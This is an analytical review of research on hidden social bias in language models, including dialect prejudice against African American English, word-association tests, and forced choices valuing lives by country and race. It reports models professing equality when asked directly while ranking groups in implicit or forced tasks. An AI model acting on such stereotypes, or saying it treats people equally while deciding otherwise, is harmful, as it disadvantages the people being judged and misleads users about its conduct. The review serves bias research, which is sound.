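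Hofmann and colleagues also say that the models' stereotypes about AAE speakers are more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. This comparison is uneven because the survey participants answered an open question about race, while the models judged the people who wrote anonymous tweets. If people had judged the tweets, they too might have chosen harsher words than they did for the group. The like-for-like comparison is between the surveys and the models' answers when race was named, which were more positive than people's for every model except GPT-2. The gap between a model's answers about the tweets and its answers when race was named doesn't depend on the surveys.

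### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

The same method works with occupations instead of adjectives. The average score across 84 occupations was slightly negative (−0.046), so the models were, on average, a little less likely to assign these jobs to AAE speakers. The jobs they associated least with AAE included psychologist, professor and economist, while those they associated most with it included cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian.

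Jobs with higher AAE scores tended to have less prestige. On a prestige scale from 1 to 9, a job whose score was 0.1 higher tended to rank 0.78 points lower, and the scores accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in prestige. This result comes from the older models. For GPT-3.5, the slope was much flatter and not statistically distinguishable from zero, and GPT-4 was excluded because too few of its probabilities were available.

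The experiments on criminal cases included the newer models. One prompt described someone accused of an unspecified crime, quoted a tweet as the person's statement, and continued with "He should be". The researchers compared the probabilities that the models gave to "convicted" and "acquitted". A second prompt described someone who had committed first-degree murder, and the two options were "life" and "death". The tweets had nothing to do with any crime.

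| Model | Convicted, AAE | Convicted, standard | Death, AAE | Death, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 68.7% | 62.1% | 27.7% | 22.8% |
| GPT-2 | 67.3% | 63.6% | 39.4% | 29.2% |
| RoBERTa | 72.7% | 60.9% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| T5 | not tested | not tested | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-4 | 49.8% | 35.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The overall pattern has exceptions among the small models. The base versions of RoBERTa and T5 chose death more often for standard English.

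The conviction rates in the table are informative only as a comparison between dialects, so they don't show that GPT-4 convicts half of all AAE speakers. To correct for a model's general preference for one word, the researchers divided each word's probability after a tweet by its probability in the same prompt without a tweet. Suppose a model gives "acquitted" a probability of 0.3 and "convicted" 0.2 after a tweet, but 0.4 and 0.1 without one. The adjusted values are 0.75 and 2, so this counts as a conviction even though "acquitted" was the more likely word. The difference in convictions between the dialects is large for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at 18 and 14.5 percentage points.

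### Prejudice or unfamiliar text?

Models see much less AAE than standard English in training, and they might respond badly to any text that looks odd. Hofmann and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured stereotype strength, the average score of the adjectives people chose for African Americans in 1933 minus the average score of the other adjectives.

The first test compared AAE with other dialects. Stories in AAE had a stereotype strength of 0.029, compared with 0.015 for the same stories in Appalachian English and 0.006 in Indian English. The Indian English figure was not significantly above zero. A general dislike of dialects would not produce this order. AAE "finna" also evoked the stereotypes about twice as strongly as Southern "fixin to", which has a similar meaning and also refers to the near future.

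They then garbled the standard English tweets by inserting, deleting and replacing letters and words at random. This text evoked the stereotypes less strongly than AAE did (0.048 compared with 0.097), even though the models predicted it much less accurately, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation. An invented error, "he am going", had no significant effect, whereas "she be drinking" and similar phrases had the strongest effect of the eight AAE features tested. These short phrases also avoid the translation problems in the tweets.

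Random noise still produced half the effect, which is a lot. Hofmann and colleagues reply that some random changes happen to imitate AAE, for example by dropping "is" or the last letter of "going". That is plausible, but the unfamiliarity of the text may also account for part of the effect.

Abdullah and Orji (2026) found more support for that possibility in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*. They applied the method to ten open-weight models (those whose developers have published the weights), asking about tenants, neighbours and roommates. They added two Nigerian varieties, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The harder a variety was for the models to predict, the more strongly they tied it to negative adjectives, with a correlation of 0.92. But this correlation was calculated from only four points, one for each variety. It also can't explain why the models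 tied Pidgin speakers to "corrupt" and "foreign" but AAE speakers to "shady" and "unstable".

The score for a single adjective can be misleading. In their results for roommates, AAE raised the probability of both "dirty" and "clean", and Pidgin raised both "loud" and "quiet" by almost the same amount. The high score for "loud" alone would have looked like a stereotype. Stereotype strength is less vulnerable to this problem because it subtracts the scores of other adjectives. The effects were also small. Swapping dialects moved the probabilities only 1.03 to 1.51 times as much as swapping trivial descriptions such as "likes red" and "likes blue".

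### Why human feedback widened the gap

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model that OpenAI had trained without human feedback. They rated the five strongest adjectives for favourability, from −2 to 2. When the prompt named race, favourability rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When the prompt contained AAE, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which is not a significant change. The gap between the two kinds of prompt grew from about 1.4 points to 2.1, entirely because the model became more positive about Black people when race was explicit. There is no good evidence that human feedback made the judgements of AAE speakers worse.

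The researchers think this happens because developers know about overt racism and train against it, but the usual human feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Kalluri, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI in *Covert Racism in AI* that the companies were "playing whack-a-mole". Reward models, which developers use to score responses during this training, may even make the unequal treatment worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites work in which they were on average 4 percent less accurate on text in AAE.

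GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are commercial products that may differ in other ways, so it is better to test the same model before and after training. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning to What?* with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using several methods of training on human preferences. Training barely changed the models' associations with AAE and changed those with explicit mentions of race more, which supports the original finding.

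Other results differed in these models. Llama 3 associated AAE with both very unfavourable and very favourable adjectives, and standard English with neutral ones. When the prompt named race, the adjectives most strongly associated with African Americans were unfavourable on average in every model tested. So these models showed the same resistance to training, but not the favourable overt stereotypes of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Barnhart and colleagues warn that the overt measurements are noisy because they average over only a few words for race, compared with thousands of tweets for dialect.

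### Repetitions on newer models

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini to rate the same tweet pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. A user could see such a rating, unlike a probability that only a researcher would look up. All three models rated the AAE tweets worse. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, but grew when they rated both versions together, as a system ranking applicants might. For DeepSeek-V3, the differences grew by an average of 52 percent.

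When the tweets were rated one at a time, they differed most in how articulate, incoherent or unsophisticated they seemed, and hardly at all in how determined they seemed. Because the prompts asked about the content of the tweet, some of these differences may reflect a judgement about formality rather than the author's character, though the differences in politeness and intelligence are harder to explain that way.

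Kondapally and colleagues also report that labelling the dialect often increased the bias, which they say contradicts Hofmann and colleagues' findings. The increase appeared mainly when the models compared two tweets. The labels also differed, since Hofmann and colleagues named a race instead of showing a tweet, while Kondapally and colleagues showed the tweet and named its dialect. A model could easily have learned to speak well of Black people without learning to rate a tweet more highly because it is labelled "AAVE", another name for AAE.

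GPT-5 is the most recent major model in this line of work, and researchers tested it in German. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that GPT-5, Llama and every other model in the study rated dialect speakers less favourably than speakers of Standard German. According to AIhub's article of the same title (2025), the bias remained when dialect was compared with artificially garbled Standard German, and larger models were more biased than smaller ones in the same family. Hofmann and colleagues had also found stronger prejudice against AAE in larger models.

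Repeat studies have found the same harsher judgement of dialect in models up to 2025, but none tested judgements about AAE speakers on GPT-5 or its successors, or on any Claude or Gemini model. The only evidence for GPT-5.5 concerns reasoning, not judgements about speakers. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that models including GPT-5.5 reasoned less well about problems written in AAE than about the same problems in standard English.

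### Is the prejudice on "a deeper level"?

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism on the surface while the models maintain it "on a deeper level". However, they measured both covert and overt stereotypes using the models' next-word probabilities, which are outputs, and did not read the models' activations. The contrast they found is between two kinds of prompt.

One explanation for the contrast is that the model infers from the dialect that the author is Black, then applies a stereotype that it suppresses when the prompt names race. Another is that the model never infers the author's race, but learned from its training text to link "finna" with "lazy", separately from anything it learned about the word "Black". Human feedback may then have changed only its associations with "Black". In that case, the model would not be suppressing a stereotype when it gives favourable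 answers about Black people. The output probabilities are consistent with both explanations.

Telling them apart requires examining activations, and two studies have begun to do this. Yang trained probes on the activations of nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models as they answered reasoning problems, and the probes distinguished AAE from standard English with at least 99 percent accuracy. This is not very surprising, since the difference is visible in the words. The result shows that the dialect is still easy to read from the activations when the model is about to answer, but not that the model represents the author's race or attaches a stereotype to it.

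*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) describes an intervention on six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of tweets to find a direction for dialect at each layer. To choose which layers to steer, they disrupted the model's input at the dialect words and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They steered the four layers where this best restored the model's preference for continuing in AAE.

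Before steering, the models usually continued an AAE tweet in standard English when offered both options. Steering along the direction raised the share of AAE continuations by 18 to 24 percentage points. It also made the models 4 to 14 points more likely to give both versions of a tweet the same sentiment label.

Neither study measured judgements of character. A more direct test would be to erase the dialect direction and check whether "lazy" and "suspicious" lose their association with AAE, then repeat this with a direction for race. If erasing the race direction removed the association but left the model's ability to process the dialect intact, that would favour the first explanation. The second would look more likely if only erasing the dialect direction removed the association.

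## Word associations in models that pass bias tests

The tweets in Hofmann and colleagues' study never mentioned race. Bai and colleagues, who devised the workshop question about Julia and Ben, do indicate the group in their prompts, either by naming it or by using a personal name associated with it, but they ask for something that doesn't look like an opinion about the group.

Bai and colleagues first checked how GPT-4 did on ordinary bias tests. One of these, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), includes questions that the text doesn't settle, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep a job. On 98 percent of these questions, GPT-4 correctly answered that there wasn't enough information. In a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about individuals, its answer was yes for 90.3 percent of women and 89.5 percent of men, and the rates for five racial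 groups differed by no more than two percentage points. A third test compared the sentiment and emotion of texts that GPT-4 wrote about different groups and also showed little difference.

### The word association test

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people sort words and faces with two keys while a computer times them. People typically respond faster when Black faces share a key with unpleasant words than when they share one with pleasant words. In the version for models, which doesn't use timing, the model is given words such as "wedding", "salary", "relatives" and "office" in random order and instructed to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each.

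The published formula for the score is

bias = (wedding words given to Julia / all words given to Julia) + (office words given to Ben / all words given to Ben) − 1

A score of 1 means that the model followed the stereotype completely, and −1 means that it reversed it completely.

Suppose there are seven wedding words and seven office words. The model gives Julia three wedding words and one office word, and gives Ben the other four wedding words and six office words. Julia has 4 words and Ben has 10, so the score is 3/4 + 6/10 − 1 = 0.35. When Bai and colleagues work through the same case in their paper, they divide by the number of words in each category instead and get 3/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.29.

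The two methods agree when each name gets half the words, but can differ a lot when one name gets nearly all of them. If Julia gets a single wedding word and Ben gets everything else, the printed formula gives 0.54 and the other method gives 0.14. Later studies have used both, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Claude 3 models, and four models based on Llama. They tested for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and reported bias for 19 of them. The 19 include sexual orientation, where the models on average favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. The table gives some of GPT-4's results under three wordings of the instruction.

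| What GPT-4 paired | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" with unpleasant and pleasant words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Women's and men's names with family and career words | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| "Old" and "young" with unpleasant and pleasant words | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Typically Black and white surnames with unpleasant and pleasant words | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
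| Arab or Muslim and European names with unpleasant and pleasant words | −1.00 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

In the study's most striking result, GPT-4 almost always tied "black" to words like "horrible" (first row). It showed no such tendency with surnames (fourth row), which casts some doubt on the first result. "Black" and "white" are also colours with a long history of figurative use, so the first result may reflect more than race. Apsel and Jones make a similar point about "dark" and "light" in the skin tone test. The surname results aren't stable, though, since GPT-4 had scored 0.32 for Black surnames and 0.89 for Hispanic ones in a pilot a few months earlier. The gender result is harder to dismiss, because "Julia" and "Ben" have no second meaning.

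### From associations to decisions

The second test extends the workshop question to all 21 stereotypes. A stereotyped assignment counts as 1 and the reverse as 0, so an unbiased model should average 0.5. Some choices are mild, such as deciding which of two preschoolers in a drawing competition, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Others concern jobs. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend candidates with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and those with white names for supervisor positions. In one version of the test, the eight models averaged 0.64 and GPT-4 averaged 0.60, so the decisions were less biased than many of the associations.

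The model writes the two people's profiles itself, so a stereotype can enter before it makes any decision. In one published reply, the model puts Jason in charge of a project for his confidence and dominance, and gives Sandra a supporting role because her profile describes her as submissive and obedient. The bias is in the profiles, since an employer who received them from someone else could reasonably make the same choice.

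To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt and fitted an equation to 617 replies:

log-odds of a stereotyped decision = 0.457 + 0.986 × association score

The coefficient b = 0.986 means that a one-point rise in the association score multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. The equation predicts a stereotyped decision 37 percent of the time at a score of −1, 61 percent at 0 and 81 percent at 1, so GPT-4 favours the stereotype even without an association. Adding the score to the equation improved its fit by only about 10 percent on a standard measure.

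The single prompt is also a problem because by the time GPT-4 picks a workshop leader, it has already written a list that includes "wedding – Julia", and it may simply be staying consistent with that list. Bai and colleagues needed the single prompt to match each list with a decision. One could separate the two explanations by giving GPT-4 a list it hadn't written, with the pairings reversed, and seeing whether its decisions reversed too.

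The association score poorly predicts which of two models will decide more fairly. Larger models had stronger associations but not more biased decisions. Llama2Chat-7B had the weakest associations of the eight models, averaging 0.03, yet in one version of the decision test it made the most stereotyped choices, averaging 0.73 on the prompts it answered.

### Choosing between two people and judging one

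GPT-4 looked much fairer when the prompt described one person and asked for a yes or no. It approved Julia to lead a career workshop 94 percent of the time, and Ben 100 percent. For a workshop on home life, it approved Julia every time but Ben only 69 percent of the time, which accounted for most of the remaining stereotyping. Averaged over all the stereotypes, GPT-4 also answered yes least often when the prompt proposed an unfavourable role for someone from the advantaged group.

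Asking a model to choose between two people can reveal a preference that doesn't show when it judges each one separately. If a model very slightly favours Ben for the management workshop, it can approve both people when asked separately and still pick Ben every time it has to choose. Kondapally and colleagues found the same kind of amplification in side-by-side ratings of tweets. Bai and colleagues also suggest, without having tested it, that human feedback training may have strengthened biases that appear in comparisons, because the training itself relies on comparing responses.

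Which format matters more depends on how the system is used. A system that shortlists one candidate from many applicants makes relative decisions, while one that checks each loan application against a fixed standard makes absolute decisions.

### Whether GPT-4 notices

Bai and colleagues also report that GPT-4 largely failed to detect the bias in its own answers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because, according to their supplementary material, they used OpenAI's moderation tool, which scores text for harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The tool has no category for stereotypes, and a list that pairs "wedding" with "Julia" fits none of the categories it does have. For most stereotypes, it flagged no replies.

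In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT completed one of Bai and colleagues' word lists. When asked whether it could be wrong, it immediately pointed out the bias in its pairings. This is only one conversation, and the question hints at a mistake, but it suggests that the model can recognize the stereotype when prompted to look for it. Instructing GPT-4 to treat all groups equally also lowered its average association score from 0.40 to 0.24.

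### The older dispute over embeddings

Before chatbots, researchers measured associations in word embeddings, the vectors that language systems use to represent words. The usual method, the Word Embedding Association Test, uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If "brother" has an average similarity of 0.5 to career words and 0.3 to family words, the difference is 0.2 in favour of career. The test compares these differences for male and female words.

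Much research on reducing bias assumed that an embedding with a better bias score would produce a fairer system. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this by making embeddings more or less biased and using them in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to and systems that detect hate speech. Across hundreds of trained models in English and Spanish, they found no reliable correlation between the embedding's bias score and the system's bias, and in most conditions the correlation was absent or negative. It was clearest in the pronoun task, which used the same career words as the embedding test, but it appeared there with only one of the two types of embedding.

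The earlier result arose partly, but not entirely, because the two measures tested for different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, chose words so that both measures would target the same bias. They found moderate to high correlations for some tasks, but little or none for others.

Bai and colleagues matched their decisions to their word lists for this reason. They had no access to GPT-4's embeddings, so they used separate embedding models from OpenAI as stand-ins. GPT-4's word associations correlated with the embedding scores at r = 0.36 for single prompts and r = 0.72 when averaged by stereotype. Averaging raises the correlation by canceling out noise between prompts, but it leaves only 21 data points. The embedding scores were also much worse than GPT-4's word associations at predicting its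 decisions, improving the fit by 1.5 percent.

Since the stand-ins may have had different training data from GPT-4, Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, whose internals are open. The correlation by stereotype reached 0.73 at layer 13 but was only 0.30, and not statistically significant, at the last layer. The 0.73 is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest of 32 layers. Llama's word associations predicted its decisions, but embedding scores from the last layer did not. Embeddings may therefore help show a model's associations, but its decisions still need to be tested directly.

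### Does the task create the pattern?

The instruction requires a name after every word and forbids any other text, so a model can't respond that the words are unrelated to Julia or Ben. It might well treat the exercise as a sorting puzzle, assigning pleasant words to one name and unpleasant words to the other.

The published results suggest that this happens. Over 50 runs with Black and white surnames, Claude 3 Opus averaged −0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.55 to −0.03. Nearly every run must have scored close to 1 or −1 to produce an interval that wide. Claude apparently split the words neatly by group each time, but which group got the pleasant ones varied between runs. A single reply can therefore look extremely prejudiced even when the model has almost no consistent preference. But forced pairing can't explain a pattern that keeps the same direction over many runs,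 such as GPT-4's for gender and careers.

In a statistics blog post, *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica (2024) argues that these associations are unsurprising, because with so many possible prompts, someone can always find one that alignment training didn't cover. Some associations are also worth keeping, because a model should know that men have historically worked outside the home more often than women. Jessica suggests judging a demonstration of bias partly by how likely the task is to come up in practice. By that standard, bias in ranking résumés matters more than bias in pairing words.

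Bai and colleagues accept much of this. They don't want a model with no associations either, and they offer the word test as a first indicator of where to look for biased decisions. For the gender decisions, they also asked the model who *should* do something, so that no one could defend its answer as a description of the world.

They also concede that their decision task mirrors the word task, which may limit how well it represents real use. They argue that a bias test predicts decisions better when it closely resembles them. That seems right, but it also means that their correlation provides little evidence about decisions on other subjects.

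In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) found that results on the two tasks differed more. They ran the word test on seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, and most of the models tied negative words to "transgender" and positive ones to "cisgender". The models then had to give a medical appointment to either a transgender or a cisgender patient. The OpenAI and Gemini models favoured transgender patients for HIV tests and mental health appointments, while most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. A general score for negativity would not have predicted these choices, which followed stereotypes about who needs which kind of care. When asked directly, every model said both patients should be treated equally.

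Apsel and Jones explain that psychologists disagree about what the IAT measures in people. Some think it reveals attitudes that people are unable or unwilling to express, while others think it mostly picks up which concepts tend to occur together in a person's surroundings. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on whether implicit bias predicts behaviour is mixed for both people and models, and they warn against comparing human scores with model scores. Their results don't depend on the IAT being valid for people, because they concern whether GPT-4's word lists predict its own decisions. The evidence on that is the regression above, with its weaknesses.

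### Models that reason before answering

Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, object that the word test records only a model's answers, not the process behind them, whereas the IAT measures how easily people make an association. They instead count the tokens in a model's chain of thought. They instruct the model to classify men under "career" and women under "family", or the other way round, and then ask it to classify a name such as "Steve". Four of the five models they tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, generally used more reasoning tokens when the instruction went against the stereotype.

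Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for race and gender. Lee and Lai think this is probably because its safety training made it stop to flag the stereotyped instruction. If so, the length of the reasoning depends on at least two things, how difficult a pairing is for the model and how strongly the model objects to it, and counting tokens can't separate them.

Reasoning can also change the answers. Apsel and Jones gave the word test to newer models with and without reasoning, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study.

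| Model | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, compared with o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the most informative because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are different models, so they may differ in ways other than reasoning.

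Reasoning does not seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones tested this with words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" (peace, health) and "cause" (damage, illness). Reasoning did not significantly reduce these associations in any model. It therefore seems more likely that reasoning lets some models apply what they learned in training about social stereotypes. Apsel and Jones caution that these models may just be better at this particular test and still show bias elsewhere.

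In *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?*, Wu, Nian and colleagues examined chains of thought on BBQ, the question-answering test that GPT-4 had passed. They report that stereotyped reasoning steps can reinforce bias and lead to wrong conclusions. Reasoning still seems to help when it leads a model to identify the stereotype rather than rely on it.

### The same stereotype in different tasks

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared seven tasks on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1. The tasks ranged from answering a direct question about which of two people should have authority to filling in a blank or continuing a sentence. The stereotype score is the share of responses, excluding refusals, in which the model made the stereotyped choice, so 0.5 means no overall preference.

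The scores varied widely by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 when judging which of two statements about different groups was more plausible, meaning it usually went against the stereotype. When models were asked to choose between people directly, they refused 16 percent of the prompts on average and gave the stereotyped answer in 98 percent of the rest.

Kumar and colleagues say that models resist stereotypes in explicit tasks and reproduce them in implicit ones, but their own figures don't fit this very well. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23 percent of the direct choices but gave the stereotyped answer to all the others. On sentence completion, it refused under 2 percent and had a stereotype score of only 0.57. Even if every refusal counts as an unbiased answer, it gave stereotyped answers to roughly 77 percent of the direct choices, the more obvious test of bias, and 56 percent of the sentences.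 The study does show that a model's result on one task is a poor guide to its result on another.

In the fill-in-the-blank task, models also refused negative prompts more often than positive ones. They declined 8.7 percent of prompts that linked a caste to a negative description such as "polluted", but only 1 percent of those with a positive one such as "pure". They readily completed a sentence about a "pure" person with "Brahmin", an upper caste. A developer who checks only for insults would miss this association, even though reserving praise for one group also ranks the others below it.

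The stereotypes that researchers have studied least were often the strongest. Caste scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for race. Kumar and colleagues counted one published benchmark for caste and seven for race, and they think developers may concentrate on the biases that benchmarks measure. But the pattern has exceptions. Stereotypes about countries scored 0.65, the same as gender, although there was one benchmark for countries and eight for gender.

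Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Apsel and Jones repeated the relative decision test, so the evidence that word associations predict decisions still comes from GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B. These prompts also don't show why a model that rejects a stereotype in one task reproduces it in another. Researchers have begun to study that question by comparing models before and after alignment training.

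## Professed equality and forced choices about whose life counts

A model that declines to call one group better than another may also say that it values all people equally. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for a model's actual priorities by giving it thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Of the 11 countries they compared, it placed the highest value on lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India, and the lowest on lives in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States.

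The researchers mention the claim of equality only in passing, writing that GPT-4o "may deny" preferring some lives over others if asked outright. They measured choices instead, and critics dispute whether those choices amount to a preference at all.

### From choices to a utility scale

In each prompt, Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. According to a later version of the paper, they asked every question 20 times, ten with the outcomes in each order. Their main set had 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and they tested 23 models.

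They then looked for a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model favours it. Since a model doesn't always give the same answer, they treat each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ*x*² + σ*y*²)]

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts a difference into a probability. Φ(0) is 0.5, so a model with equal utilities for two outcomes picks each half the time.

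Take an invented example with two countries, P and Q, where every variance is 0.5, so the square root equals 1. For both P and Q, the model prefers saving 100 people to saving 10 from the same country in 19 of 20 answers. That is a probability of 0.95, which corresponds to a utility difference of 1.64. The model prefers saving 10 people from P to saving 10 from Q in 13 of 20 answers, a probability of 0.65, which corresponds to a difference of 0.39. Only differences matter, so we can set the lowest utility to zero.

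| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| 10 people from Q survive | 0 |
| 10 people from P survive | 0.39 |
| 100 people from Q survive | 1.64 |
| 100 people from P survive | 2.03 |

These utilities also predict choices that weren't used to fit them. For example, the model should choose saving 100 people from Q over saving 10 from P about 90 percent of the time, since the difference in utility is 1.25. Mazeika and colleagues tested their fits on pairs they had held back. The utilities for GPT-4o correctly predicted which outcome it favoured in 92.0 percent of these pairs, compared with 50.3 percent for a program that answered at random. The largest models also preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 percent of the time, which is further evidence that the choices aren't noise.

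### From utilities to rates of exchange

To compare countries, the researchers fit a curve for each one,

U(*N*) = *a* × ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of people. In the example, *a* is 1.64 / ln 10 = 0.71 for both countries, and P's curve lies 0.39 higher. Saving *N* people from Q matches saving 10 from P when 0.71 × ln(*N*/10) = 0.39, which gives *N* = 17. The model values one person from P as much as 1.7 people from Q.

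Now suppose the model responds less to numbers, and prefers saving 100 people to saving 10 in only 13 of 20 answers. Its preference between the countries hasn't changed, but 100 people from Q now match 10 from P, so the rate has risen from 1.7 to 10. A rate of ten to one can therefore come from either a strong preference between countries or a weak response to numbers, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

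### What the probes found

Mazeika and colleagues also trained probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. The probes did little better than chance with Llama-3.2-1B, but with Llama-3.3-70B they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities. The larger model's activations evidently carry information about which outcomes it will choose.

This is weaker support for the country results than it may seem. The outcomes differed enormously in how good they were, so a probe could score well by separating $5,000 from a coffee mug without detecting any difference between Nigerians and Americans. The probes and the ten-to-one rate also come from different models, and a probe alone can't show that Llama uses this information when it chooses.

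### With and without a neutral answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o ranked countries because the prompt gave it no way to decline. They asked it to compare every pair of the same 11 countries on a scale from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. When the scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for every pair. When they removed that option, its answers formed a ranking. They concluded that such answers result largely from the question format and do not reveal stable preferences.

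But a model would also answer "No preference" if alignment training had taught it to profess equality, regardless of what else that training left unchanged. Khan and colleagues may have made the measurement missing from *Utility Engineering*. In their experiment, one model always professes equality when the format allows it and ranks countries when it doesn't.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a model can express indifference even in a forced choice. When GPT-4o has no clear preference, it tends to answer "A" whichever outcome comes first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to answer "B". For example, GPT-4o always picked "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000 it picked the same outcome in either order. Averaging over both orders turns a constant "A" into an even split, and it made the utilities fit better across many models. If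 GPT-4o were completely indifferent between American and Nigerian lives, its averaged answers should have been close to even.

I find it hard to reject either side's evidence, and a weak preference that acts as a tie-breaker would explain both results.

GPT-4's answers about Julia and Ben in the workshop test fit the same explanation. A tie-breaker of this kind is different from a willingness to sacrifice ten Americans, but it could still matter wherever someone uses a model to rank people.

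Other models also choose a neutral answer when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models direct questions about their preferences and let them answer that they had an equal preference or that it depends. They gave one of these answers to between 48.2 and 100 percent of the questions. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to choose between two patients who differed only in how far they were to blame for their illness, and the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random. Renaming that option "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made little difference. Fewer answers went to it when it was called "decline to choose", but most still did. The study contrasts this with earlier work by Dickerson and colleagues, in which models readily chose between patients who differed in ways that could legitimately matter, so the models don't seem generally reluctant to choose. Neither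 *Mind the Gap* nor *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* compares social groups, but the second suggests that a model might allocate a scarce treatment by lottery if that option were available.

### Wording and measures

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities stayed stable when they changed the language, punctuation, phrasing and answer labels. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities from different versions correlated strongly. This shows that the overall order of the outcomes is stable, but the country rates depend on and magnify small gaps between countries. Two sets of utilities can correlate almost perfectly because lives score far above coffee mugs in both, and still differ on those gaps.

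The wording also makes it unclear what the model is choosing. The model has to pick which state of the world it would prefer, as if it were hearing two pieces of news, and isn't told that the people in the other option will die. Someone might be happier to hear of ten recoveries in a country with few hospitals than ten in a country with many, without thinking that anyone's life is worth more.

Khan and colleagues found that much smaller changes can affect models' answers to questions about cultural values. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 survey questions. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. In a simulated hiring task, the models' preferences between cover letters also changed when the prompt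 asked them to give reasons first. The letters differed in cultural tone, such as individualist or collectivist, but not in the applicant's stated nationality.

### Repetitions on newer models

The widest repetition is *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (2025), in which the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium ran the published code on models available in October 2025. Arctotherium writes with an evident political slant, had little money for checks, and used forced choices with reasoning switched off. The country ranking found in GPT-4o did not hold across models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices, a life in Nigeria, the highest-ranked country, was worth only 33 percent more than one in France, the lowest. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked Americans first, though Claude Sonnet 4.5's ranking was much like GPT-4o's.

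The results for race were more uniform. Most models valued white lives far below others. GPT-5 valued them at about one twentieth as much, while Grok 4 Fast valued the groups roughly equally. All models preferred saving women to saving men, though the gap was small for Grok 4 Fast.

These results depend on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued white people much less than other groups when the outcome was a cure for terminal illness, and about half as much when it was extra years of healthy life. When the outcome was deaths, it valued Middle Easterners least, although many of its answers were unusable. GPT-5 appeared to value people from different countries almost equally, but Arctotherium measured countries by deaths and races by terminal illness, so the contrast between the country and race results may come from the measure.

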